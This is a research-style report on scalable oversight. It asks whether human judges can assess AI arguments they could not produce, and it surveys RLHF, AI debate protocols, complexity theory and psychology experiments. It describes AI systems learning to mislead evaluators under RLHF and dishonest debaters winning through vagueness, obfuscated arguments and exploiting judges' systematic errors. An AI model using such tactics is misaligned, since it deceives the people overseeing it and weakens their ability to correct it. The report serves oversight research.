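# Whether people can judge arguments they could not have produced, and what this means for overseeing AI

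## What overseeing a stronger AI asks of a human judge

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems whose outputs people cannot reliably judge unaided. The term has had two senses. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) recounts that Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 for the problem of making good use of limited human oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) uses it for supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Adding staff can relieve a shortage of human time, but it helps much less if nobody on the staff can tell a good output from a bad one.

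Most proposals for dealing with that shortage of ability assume that checking an argument is easier than producing it. This is often true in ordinary life. A reader can follow a proof she would never have found, and a client can see that an architect's plan has no staircase. It is less obvious that the same holds when a person judges the arguments of a more able machine. The evidence comes from fields that seldom cite one another, including the theory of computation, the psychology of reasoning, research on mathematics teaching and trials with AI systems.

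### Why training needs good judges

Developers have no formula for a good essay or a sound research plan, so they train AI systems partly on people's judgments of the results. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the general method. A person rates what the system produces, and a separate program, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings. The system then practises by trial and error (reinforcement learning) and becomes more likely to produce whatever earns a high predicted rating. For language models, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The person never has to demonstrate the task, so a system can in principle learn to do things the person cannot, but it also learns the wrong things if the person rates badly.

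*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes between whether an output is correct, whether a person with a few minutes to look at it approves of it, and how much approval the reward model predicts. Training optimizes for the prediction. Raters' random errors mostly average out over many ratings, but the model can earn reward by exploiting a consistent weakness, such as a preference for confident prose.

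Wen and colleagues reported that this happened in practice. After training, evaluators approved 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points more of the outputs while correctness hardly changed, and in one reading-comprehension set-up the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. The size of these effects deserves little weight. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that the reward model was never given the story the questions were about. The model being trained was given so little of it that 86 to 88% of examples lacked the information needed to determine the answer. When Chandna and colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, accuracy rose to 72% over training. They did not repeat the human study, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates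 an incentive to mislead.

The problem gets worse when the AI system knows more or can do more than the person rating it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, also from the institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider AI agents that do safety research, where many tasks lack clear criteria and human judgement is systematically flawed. They argue that agents trained to win reviewers' approval will mostly make the errors that reviewers are least likely to catch. Some errors may not resemble human mistakes, and some arguments may be impossible for any human to follow. This case rests mainly on reasoning about how training works, but it does mean that a judge's record of catching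 mistakes by students or colleagues may overstate how well she would catch an AI's.

### Methods that lean on evaluation

In direct rating, a person scores an output or picks the better of two. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019), an early call for experiments on human judges, lists reasons to expect direct rating to fail on hard questions. People have biases and lack specialist knowledge, and some problems (the paper's example is designing the best transit system) take more computation than a person can manage.

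A model can help a human rater by pointing out possible flaws in an output. The rater's task then shifts from finding flaws to deciding whether the alleged flaws are real. Leike and colleagues proposed a recursive version, in which agents trained on human ratings help people rate the next, more capable agent. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2022 finding by Saunders and colleagues that larger models write better critiques but also produce outputs that are harder to criticise.

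In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks the winner. Training rewards only winning. Irving and Askell illustrate this with a choice of holiday between Alaska and Bali. One debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the other replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who would never have thought of passports can still weigh that exchange. The hope is that with skilled debaters the honest side wins, because it can always point out the flaw in a false argument. Formal results support this for idealised judges, but whether it holds for people has to be tested separately.

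Researchers test such methods in sandwiching experiments, an idea that Bowman and colleagues took from Cotra. They choose a task that a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without help from the experts, who only mark the results at the end. In Bowman and colleagues' trial, an answer key stood in for the experts, and five participants worked on each of two sets of questions. Participants who simply chatted with an unreliable assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and their own unaided scores by up to 36.

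Direct rating is in everyday use, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using any of the more elaborate protocols in production.

### The assumption and the threshold hypothesis

Leike and colleagues assume that, for many important tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the behaviour that leads to it. "Easier" may mean that it takes less labour or fewer insights, or it may have a meaning like the one in computational complexity theory. The usual reason, which *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) repeats for language models, is that producing an answer requires searching a vast space of possibilities, whereas evaluating one does not. Leike and colleagues concede an exception for yes-or-no questions, where an answer takes no effort to produce but may be hard to check. They argue that the assumption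 holds again if the user also asks for an explanation, because explanations are typically easier to evaluate than to produce. Evidence is needed that this is true of explanations when the judges are human.

Even if judging an argument is easier than producing it, judging may still be too hard for oversight to work. Checking a proof, for example, may take a tenth of the insight needed to find it and still be beyond the person checking. Oversight requires judges to tell whether arguments they could not have produced are sound, and to be right often enough that their judgments can be used to train the AI. They must do this even when the AI is more capable than they are and has learned what persuades people.

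Irving and Askell thought a strong enough judge could follow arguments she could not have come up with, by checking them for consistency with one another and with facts within her reach. An honest debater can show her where to look for facts she can check, and the debate can expose her bias if she is willing to adjust. But they wrote that a judge who happily accepts misleading evidence for what she already believes rewards the debater who supplies it, so the best strategy is to exploit her.

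In this model, debate is an amplifier. This led them to the threshold hypothesis, that debate works for judges above some level of ability but fails for judges below it and makes their errors worse. They called the model only an intuition. The region between success and failure might be very wide, or the threshold might vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall short on many of them. They also did not know which side of the threshold people are on, if there is one.

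In *Safety at OpenAI*, slides from the same spring, Irving (2019) called the hypothesis mostly an educated guess and said that humans feel close to the line. He argued that life evolved slowly for some four billion years and then humans took over the world within about 70,000, as might happen if they had barely crossed some threshold of reasoning. This is thin support, because humans did this together, with writing and many chances to correct mistakes, and a judge reading a transcript for twenty minutes has few of these advantages.

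The hypothesis sets a threshold for the judge's own level, and Irving hoped that above it debate might work against debaters of almost any strength. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* summarises measurements by Engels and colleagues (2025) that look less encouraging. In four games, every oversight protocol became less successful as the overseen system grew stronger.

### What researchers still want to know about judges

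Irving and Askell wanted to know how well untrained people judge, whether one can pick out the good judges, and whether skill at judging carries over from one field to another. Some amateur forecasters beat professionals year after year, and Irving and Askell hoped to find or train similar "superjudges".

In an agenda that builds on their list, UK AISI asks whether training would improve if developers gave more weight to confident raters, or to raters whose confidence has proved accurate. It also asks whether it helps to combine several raters' judgments, let raters confer first, or give them more time. Laypeople can sometimes recognize a trustworthy expert by tone or crispness, but nobody knows whether AI systems give comparable signals. Other questions on the agenda are what a judge should ask a strong model, and whether people with weaker AI assistants ignore the assistants' advice or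 follow it uncritically.

Other items concern the protocols themselves. Early human studies at OpenAI found that dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or arguments whose flaws are hard to find. A form of cross-examination seemed to fix the ambiguity problem, but more recent human experiments have not used it. Prover-estimator debate, a newer design meant to deal with hidden flaws, has not yet been tested with human participants. UK AISI also wants to know whether small changes in what judges see produce large changes in what they decide. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five bottlenecks in human supervision, of which "expertise-limited verification" applies most directly to judges who could not have produced what they are judging.

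### Three people who cannot produce an argument

People may be unable to produce an argument for different reasons. Some have the skill but failed to find the argument this time, like a chess player who misses a winning move but sees it at once when a friend points it out. Psychologists call a simpler version of this the gap between recall and recognition, and *The Future of Facts* (2026) gives the example of remembering a name versus picking it from a list. Others never had the skill, so a step that an expert would find suspicious looks to them like any other step. Still others had the skill but lost it through disuse. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds an economic model in which machines take over people's work, people lose experience, and checking the machines becomes more expensive. The model assumes that losing experience makes checking more expensive, so it isn't evidence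 that this happens.

Much of the encouraging evidence about judging arguments concerns people who had the skill to produce the argument but didn't think of it, whereas a layperson judging a superhuman mathematician never had that skill.

Lacking facts also differs from lacking ability. In an information gap, the judge could make the argument herself if someone gave her the facts. Irving and Askell's toy experiment involves only this kind of gap. Two debaters see a photograph and argue over whether it shows a cat or a dog, while the judge sees only the rectangles they draw and a single pixel from each at the end. If she could see the photograph, she would not need the debate. In a skill gap, the facts are not enough. Irving and Askell also staged informal debates on theoretical computer science before lay judges. In one, even the layperson who had been present throughout misunderstood the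 question and picked the liar. In a later debate, where a judge could ask questions along the way, every judge picked the honest side. Irving and Askell do not offer these debates as data, but the debates show that in a skill gap the judge may also misunderstand what the dispute is about, and the honest debater may not notice.

Experiments often use an information gap because it is easy to create. In half of Bowman and colleagues' trial, participants answered questions about a story of some 5,000 words, which they had five minutes to consult but could have understood in half an hour. The other half used exam questions, many of which call for specialist knowledge. Even there, the gain from using the assistant need not reflect skill at judging. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, reanalysed the data and found that on the exam questions people did worse when they talked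 with the assistant for more than one turn. They suggest that participants may have answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the machine. That strategy does better than either the person or the machine alone as long as people know things the machine does not, but the advantage shrinks as models improve.

### How to measure a judge

The simplest measure is verdict accuracy, the share of arguments that a judge correctly accepts or rejects. It means little unless compared with the score from guessing, which is 50% when there are two equally likely options. A judge can often beat that score without evaluating the arguments. In one of Recchia and colleagues' 2025 experiments, the model was right on 75% of the questions, so a participant who always agreed with it would score 75%.

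Accuracy also mixes up two qualities, discrimination and response bias. Take two invented judges who each read 50 sound and 50 unsound arguments:

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts, of 50 sound arguments | 45 | 25 |
| Accepts, of 50 unsound arguments | 25 | 5 |
| Verdict accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Hit rate | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 1.28 | 1.28 |

The hit rate is the share of sound arguments that a judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unsound ones that she accepts. Signal detection theory, which *Can we trust the judge* proposes for modelling the judges of AI debates, combines them into a measure of discrimination:

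d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Judge A scores 1.28 − 0 and Judge B scores 0 − (−1.28), so both have a d′ of 1.28. They separate sound from unsound arguments equally well and differ only in that A leans toward accepting and B toward rejecting. With the same d′ and no leaning, either would judge about 74% of arguments correctly. A judge who accepts sound and unsound arguments equally often has a d′ of zero, whatever her accuracy.

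A judge's leaning toward accepting or rejecting arguments affects their accuracy when the share of sound arguments changes. If 90 of every 100 arguments are sound, A's accuracy rises to 86% and B's falls to 54%, but A still accepts half of the unsound ones. A person who accepted every argument would be right 90% of the time, more often than either A or B. So as AI systems become right more often, it becomes easier for a judge to reach high accuracy without telling sound arguments from unsound ones.

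A judge's d′ also depends on which arguments she gets. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) considers a debate protocol that tolerates judges who are wrong on a small fraction of questions, when nobody knows which ones. Irving points out that trained debaters may steer towards those questions. If they do, a low error rate on the questions people normally meet would offer little protection.

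Error identification requires the judge to name the actual flaw in a solution, not just decide whether the solution is correct. Most oversight studies leave this out, according to *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), which assembled worked solutions in which experts had marked the errors. On a set of difficult medical questions, a single clinician identified the real error in 34% of the flawed solutions, and the best AI model did so in 80%. When sorting correct solutions from flawed ones, the clinician had an F1 score of 0.55 and the model 0.94, on a scale from 0 to 1 where accepting every solution would have scored about 0.44. Several clinicians had together set the reference answers, so one clinician working alone may be a low standard of comparison.

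In a programming task from the same collection, each argument has the right verdict on a piece of code but faulty reasons for it. Human experts correctly explained what was wrong with the reasons in only 26% of cases. The experts also often disagreed with each other, so part of that failure may be due to ambiguity in the task.

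## What the theory of computation shows about checking and producing

The idea that checking is easier than producing comes from computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computers need as problems grow. Suppose someone wants two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,051. If she tries the primes in order, she fails 22 times before reaching 83, which works. Anyone given the answer 83 × 97 can check it with one multiplication. Each extra digit in the number to be factored makes this search about three times as long, while the multiplication takes only slightly longer.

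A clever solver might notice that 8,051 is 90² − 7², which gives the factors 90 − 7 and 90 + 7, or 83 and 97. Nobody has published a method for factoring all large numbers quickly on an ordinary computer, or proved that no such method exists.

Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the input, such as its square or cube. This is polynomial time. The class P contains the yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time. The class NP contains the questions for which every "yes" has a short piece of evidence, a witness, that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Does 8,051 have a factor between 2 and 90?" is in NP, and 83 is a witness. If q is the question, x a proposed witness and H the checking procedure, the answer is yes exactly when

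∃x. H(q, x) = 1

or in words, when there is some x that the checker accepts.

Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker that can work out the answer needs no witness. Whether NP contains anything more is the P versus NP problem, which was still publicly unresolved on 28 November 2026. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reports that most computer scientists expect P ≠ NP, and the theorist Scott Aaronson wrote that week that a proof was "not far". Basu and Sabin also report that OpenAI and Anthropic published competing proofs of a related conjecture on 23 November. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) identifies it as VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that Leslie Valiant posed in 1979. Proving it would not settle P versus NP.

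Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not settle whether factoring is hard, since factoring could still be one of the easier problems in NP. The proof would also be about how computers' running time grows as problems get larger, which implies little about a particular person reading a particular argument.

### When checking is the harder part

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people get their intuition that checking is easier than producing from problems in NP, whose solutions are by definition easy to check. His counterexample is programs that halt, or eventually stop running. Anyone can write one, but no procedure can always determine whether an arbitrary program halts, as Alan Turing proved in 1936. A milder case is the product of two primes. Multiplying 83 by 97 is easy, but someone given only the result, 8,051, more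 or less has to factor it to find out whether it has exactly two prime factors.

Several readers replied that this leaves out the evidence a producer can supply. Whoever wrote the program could supply a proof that it halts, and whoever multiplied the primes could reveal them. A judge who cannot follow the evidence can ask for something simpler. One reader argued more formally that if the evidence may take any form, checking cannot be harder than producing, because the judge could ignore the evidence and run the producer's own method. That is right when judge and producer are equally powerful computers, but a layperson cannot run a superhuman mathematician's method.

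Sending work back also protects a judge only if she notices that she hasn't understood it. Defenders of the post pointed out that an adversary will look for cases that seem clear but aren't. They added that many important claims, such as that a piece of code has no security hole, cover every possible case. Critics answered that AI systems could point out such holes, which are usually easy to confirm once pointed out, even if they may be hard to find.

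The dispute then depended on whether people recognize a flaw when shown it, and neither side had much evidence. The critics knew of no security hole that people had failed to confirm after seeing it, but people probably wouldn't recognize such a case if they met one. The defenders cited the unreliability of juries, but juries can go wrong for reasons other than failing to follow a lawyer's argument. Another problem is that fixing one flaw after another never shows that none remain. Debate addresses this by treating a strong opponent's failure to find a flaw as evidence that there is none.

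### How debate narrows a dispute

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, compare the complexity classes to levels of supervision. P corresponds to tasks that a person can demonstrate, and NP to tasks that she cannot do but can recognize when someone has done them well, such as making an oddly shaped robot do a backflip. Debate is meant to go further. Take two debaters, Alice and Bob. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win exactly when

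∃x ∀y. H(q, x, y) = 1

that is, when she has a statement that survives every possible reply. More turns add more alternations of "there is" and "for all".

The paper's main example is counting primes. Checking whether a single number is prime is quick, but counting all the primes up to some huge number is slow. In a small version, Alice claims there are 12 primes from 0 to 31, when there are 11. She has to split her claim into two halves whose counts add up to 12, and Bob challenges one of them.

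| Range in dispute | Alice's claim | True count | How Alice splits it | Bob challenges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–31 | 12 | 11 | 6 + 6 | 16–31 |
| 16–31 | 6 | 5 | 3 + 3 | 24–31 |
| 24–31 | 3 | 2 | 1 + 2 | 24–27 |
| 24–27 | 1 | 0 | 1 + 0 | 24–25 |
| 24–25 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 | 25 |

Alice now has to claim that 25 is prime. The judge sees that it is 5 × 5 and awards the debate to Bob. The judge has checked five additions and one number, and never counted the primes herself. Alice could choose where to put her extra prime, but she had to put it somewhere because the halves must add up. If she had said 11 at the start, she could have defended every range that Bob picked. The full tree of possible disputes has 32 numbers at its ends, and the debate followed a single path to one of them. For all the numbers below 2¹⁰⁰, which is more than 10³⁰, the path would take 100 halvings.

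Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, a polynomial-time judge can reach the right answer through a debate with polynomially many turns, provided both debaters play perfectly. PSPACE contains every question that a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because textbooks already show that any such question can be written in the form ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …, with an easy check at the end. In the debate, the two sides take turns choosing the values of x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, and the judge does the check.

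*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a less mathematical example from software review. One AI system writes a large change to a program, and another claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first traces the function step by step. The second objects to a step that calls a library of existing code, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the program uses a different version from the one documented. A person can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the program.

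The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes out the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob either accepts them all or names one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads only Bob's choice and the three values involved. For about a million operations, that is 23 bits, less than it takes to store four typed letters. The paper also proves that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the problem's size.

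### What the theorem asks of the judge

The judge in these results is a procedure that performs the final check without error. Irving and colleagues describe the complexity results only as analogies, and they treat their central claim, that lying is harder than refuting a lie, as something to test by experiment. Their threshold hypothesis was a guess about how good a real judge has to be.

Small error rates per step add up in long arguments. Suppose a judge reads every step of a sound 100-step argument and has a 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one. If her errors are independent, she flags no steps with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so she wrongly flags at least one step in about 63% of such arguments. To reduce that to 5%, she could wrongly flag only about one sound step in 2,000.

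Debate can reduce the problem because the judge rules on only one step. This also saves her time, but more then depends on that ruling. If Bob is dishonest and picks a step at random, he wins 1% of the time. But if the same kinds of step always mislead the judge, and Bob has learned which kinds, he wins whenever the argument contains such a step, which again is 63% of the time. Alice can also exploit these mistakes. In a count of the primes up to 100, she would do better to end the dispute at 91, which looks prime but is 7 × 13, than at 25.

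The last step must also be small enough for the judge to check. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never seen. The debaters narrow it to one inference. They agree that a certain "free functor" is the "left adjoint" of a "forgetful functor", that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but disagree about whether the free functor is therefore unique. A judge who knows none of these terms might still see that the conclusion follows. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether people are good at checking statements full of words they do not understand. A debate may also be too long to follow even if each step is easy. In theory this does not matter, since an amateur can judge a game of Go by checking that each move is legal and counting the final score. But Irving and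 colleagues suspect that people who see only a few statements at a time would make more errors.

Finally, the honest debater must be able to find the flaw. In the table, Bob always knew which half of Alice's count was wrong. The theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest one can always find the flaw. No real AI system has unlimited computing power, and this was the assumption that failed in practice.

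### Obfuscated arguments

*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes debates that OpenAI ran in late 2019 with people in every role. The questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need understanding more than calculation. One is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with an air bubble in it melts (it stays the same). Debaters who understood the physics defended a right and a wrong answer before judges who did not, so the judges lacked skill and not just facts. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

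Free-form debates did not work well enough, even with very able and motivated judges who spent about an hour. Dishonest debaters pretended not to understand a question, or answered it with another question. The team therefore made each round focus on one disputed claim from the round before. Dishonest debaters then exploited vagueness. Claims had to fit into 250 characters, and if one proved hard to defend, the debater could say they had meant something else.

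The remedy for this was cross-examination, in which a debater may question a copy of the opponent saved when the opponent made the claim. The copy doesn't know where the debate went afterwards, so it can't tailor its answer to what came later. Either it gives details that expose the flaw, or different copies contradict one another and the honest debater can show this to the judge. AI systems are easy to copy, but for human debaters the team proposed using teammates who had seen only the earlier part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to a larger class, NEXP, where the evidence for an answer may be exponentially long. Barnes and colleagues thought that it helped in practice too.

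It did not help against arguments whose flaws the honest debater could not find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called these obfuscated arguments. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, so the argument must have a flaw, but neither knows where it is. The paper's simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test can show to be composite without revealing its factors. The dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest debater who could always tell which one would be able to factor the number. The debate can keep splitting the range, but at each split the honest debater has to guess which claim is false.

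Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would succeed, because a judge could learn to distrust it. They worried more about a general method in which the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant and has about an even chance of being true, then argues both that it is true and that it implies the wrong answer. The debater then does the same for each of those two claims, and so on. In their logical version, exactly one of the claims at the bottom is false, and its position is effectively random. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims at the bottom. A judge who read them all and wrongly flagged 1% of the sound ones would flag about ten sound claims, and she might still miss the false one.

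The honest debater may be unable to show the judge that a dishonest argument is flawed. An honest argument for a physics answer can also be long, and one mistake can ruin it too. In both cases, one debater says the argument is probably fine and the other says it probably contains an error. In the honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano laid out, less than half of the argument already came to about 30 claims. By the final steps, the debaters sometimes disagreed only about whether something was nearly certain or 96% likely. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably too much to ask.

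They reported that they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The evidence comes from one group working with one book of puzzles, and they had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the arguments. Still, the problem arose in ordinary language, among people who were trying to make debate work.

Barnes and Christiano conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only answers to problems in a class called MA, which is roughly NP with a checker that may toss coins. In theory, debate then loses most of its advantage over direct checking. They also connect the problem to human expertise. An expert may rightly be 90% sure of something yet unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check at every step, because her confidence comes from experience of many similar cases.

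### Protocols that do not depend on finding the flaw

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced doubly-efficient debate, in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps to win, even if the dishonest side uses exponentially many. It does this by dropping the repeated splitting. The debater must write out the whole argument in a form people can judge, so that an opponent can go through it and point to the faulty step. In the software example, the programmer would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

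*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the version of an argument that people can judge may be too long for an AI to produce, even when the AI's own version is short. If the AI's version has 1,000 steps and the length of the human version grows with the cube of that number, the human version has about a billion steps. Such polynomial growth counts as efficient in the theory of computation, but nobody could use an argument that long.

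Prover-estimator debate, described in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 paper, returns to splitting claims but changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim where she thinks Bob's estimate is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to his error. The debate continues on that subclaim until the last round, where human judgment replaces Bob's estimates.

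Suppose Alice makes a false claim and divides it into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Under the older rules, Bob had to name the false one and would usually guess wrong. Under the new rules, he can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so his estimate is off by only 10 percentage points and she gains little. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, his error falls to about one point, so she gains almost nothing from a flaw she cannot find herself.

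Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice there is a Bob with comparable computing power who keeps her average score low. The procedure they use to construct this Bob needs the true answers, so training would have to find him another way.

For an honest Alice to win, she must be able to answer every subclaim she raises, and her argument must be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of being wrong. The paper's example is a drug that two thirds of published studies favour. A quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to fail to overturn that majority. So when each favourable study has a one in four chance of failing, the conclusion can be certain to fail, and ρ is 4. A chain of 100 steps that must all hold is much less stable, with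 a ρ of 100. If one step is wrong and is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is certain to fail.

Mathematical proofs are like that chain, so the protocol may reject a correct proof because it cannot distinguish the proof from an obfuscated one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, and suggest leaving such claims to machine-checked proofs. The protocol should work better for scientific claims that rest on many independent observations. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, because rewards push the debaters towards correct answers over many questions but the judge may still be wrong about any one of them. This matters for how people would use debate. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) sets out what it would take to argue that a debate-trained AI is safe,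 and one of its four key claims is that the setting in which the AI works can tolerate some errors.

The paper's history includes a small example of a flaw that is hard to see. The July 2026 version corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The error came from the definition of stability, and three of the paper's authors found and fixed it.

### Theories of a judge who makes mistakes

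Doubly-efficient debate already allows for some inconsistency in people's answers. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version with cross-examination in which the human judge acts as a random source, who may answer the same question differently on different occasions. One debater states the probability of each next step in a computation, and the other can stop the debate and dispute a figure. Questioning the human repeatedly then settles who is right. The results require a Lipschitz condition, which means that a small change in the probabilities of the human's answers can cause only a limited change in the final result. Repeated questioning can handle random noise, but if people consistently answer some kind of question wrongly, asking them again does not help, and the theory treats their usual answer as the truth.

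More recent work makes the dependence on people explicit. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a protocol with worst-case guarantees, in which honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does. It also proves that no protocol can do essentially better on a given problem without assuming more about the structure of the human judgments. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) questions whether the PSPACE theorem carries over to real supervision and argues that the theory should centre on learning. The theorem assumes perfect players, but a debater that learns from a judge's verdicts may never play perfectly.

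*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (September 2026) comes closest to modelling the judge in this report's question, a person who checks an AI's claims and sometimes checks them badly. The model has one AI and no opponent. The person accepts a claim only if it passes a series of checks. The guarantees depend on limits, in each round, on how often a correctly performed check lets a false claim through and how often the person performs the check incorrectly.

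If these limits were, for example, 20% and 5%, a false claim would survive a round at most 25% of the time, and five independent rounds at most about once in a thousand times. If every slip by the judge led to a rejection, five rounds would also reject about 23% of true claims. Extra rounds therefore let through fewer false claims but can reject more true ones. They also do little against an AI that has found a mistake the judge makes every time, because the rounds are then no longer independent. The theory does not supply either limit. Each application needs its own, and the one for human slips can only come from watching people check arguments.

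## Experiments in which people judge arguments for problems they got wrong

Some psychology experiments on how people judge arguments are encouraging for oversight. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1, which is only 90 cents more. The correct answer is 5 cents. Many people who get this wrong change their minds when they read the argument for 5 cents, while people who got it right almost never give up their answer for a bad argument. If people judged arguments this way in general, they could oversee an AI that solves problems they get wrong.

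### The argumentative theory of reasoning

In *Why do humans reason?*, Mercier and Sperber (2011) proposed that reasoning evolved mainly so that people could persuade others and decide when to be persuaded. They offered this argumentative theory as an alternative to the view, assumed by many psychologists, that people reason to correct their own mistaken intuitions. Reasoning does that badly, since people fail simple logic tasks and, when they think over a first impression, mostly find reasons to keep it.

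They start from the problem that people depend heavily on what others tell them, but a speaker can sometimes gain by misleading. If listeners lost too much this way, they would stop listening, and there would be no point in speaking. So listeners keep track of whom to trust and check whether what they hear fits what they already believe. But if they relied only on these two checks, they would also reject true and useful information whenever it was surprising and came from someone they didn't trust. Arguments solve this problem because the speaker can start from things the listener accepts and show her that rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting it. In an example from Mercier's review *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Sarah may ignore Martin if he just tells her to take subway line B, but not if he adds that line A wasn't working this morning.

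Mercier predicts that people produce arguments differently from how they evaluate them. He expects them to produce one-sided arguments, since arguments for the other side wouldn't help them persuade anyone. He also expects them to be lazy, because answering objections as they come up takes less effort than foreseeing them all. When they evaluate other people's arguments, they should be demanding, so that weak arguments don't mislead them, but also objective, since someone who never accepts a good argument gains nothing by listening. They should be most careful when they disagree with the conclusion.

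This evolutionary account gives a reason to expect people to judge arguments better than they produce them, but only for some judges and speakers. Mercier and Sperber hold that every argument ultimately rests on intuitive judgments that one thing follows from another. A judge with no such intuitions about a subject, such as an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, has no way to evaluate the steps. The account is also about people arguing with other people, so it gives no particular reason to think that listeners' defences would work against a speaker far more able than any human.

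### People who reject their own arguments

It is hard to compare how critical people are of their own arguments and of other people's, because the arguments differ. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, avoided this problem by getting people to judge their own arguments without knowing the arguments were theirs.

The participants, 237 people recruited online, attempted five short logic puzzles, each with an unstated premise and five possible answers. One such puzzle might say that a shop sells pears and none of them are ripe, then ask what follows about the shop's fruit. The answer is that some of it isn't ripe, given the unstated premise that pears are fruit. Participants chose an answer to each puzzle and explained why.

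Participants then saw all five puzzles again. Each puzzle came with a reminder of their own answer, along with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and they could switch to that answer. On four of the puzzles, the reminder was accurate and the researchers had written the other argument. People who had got the puzzle wrong saw an argument for the right answer, and people who had got it right saw one for the most common wrong answer.

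On the remaining puzzle, the researchers presented the participant's own answer and argument as the stranger's. The reminder showed an answer she had never given, which was the right one if she had been wrong and the most common wrong one if she had been right.

Afterwards, 53% of participants said they had noticed the switch, but only about a third of those could identify which puzzle it involved. Trouche and colleagues excluded everyone who said they had noticed, along with three people whose choices were hard to classify. The other 108 rejected their own argument 56% of the time.

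A second experiment, with 174 people, added an opening stage to test how producing an argument affects people's answers. Participants gave a quick, intuitive answer, then had to justify it and could change it as they did so. Only 13% of those with a valid answer and 17% of those with an invalid one changed it, so writing a justification did little to expose mistakes. (Trouche and colleagues give the second figure as 5% in their discussion, which would strengthen the point.) The switch then followed as before. This time 46% noticed it, and the 86 people in the final analysis rejected their own argument 58% of the time.

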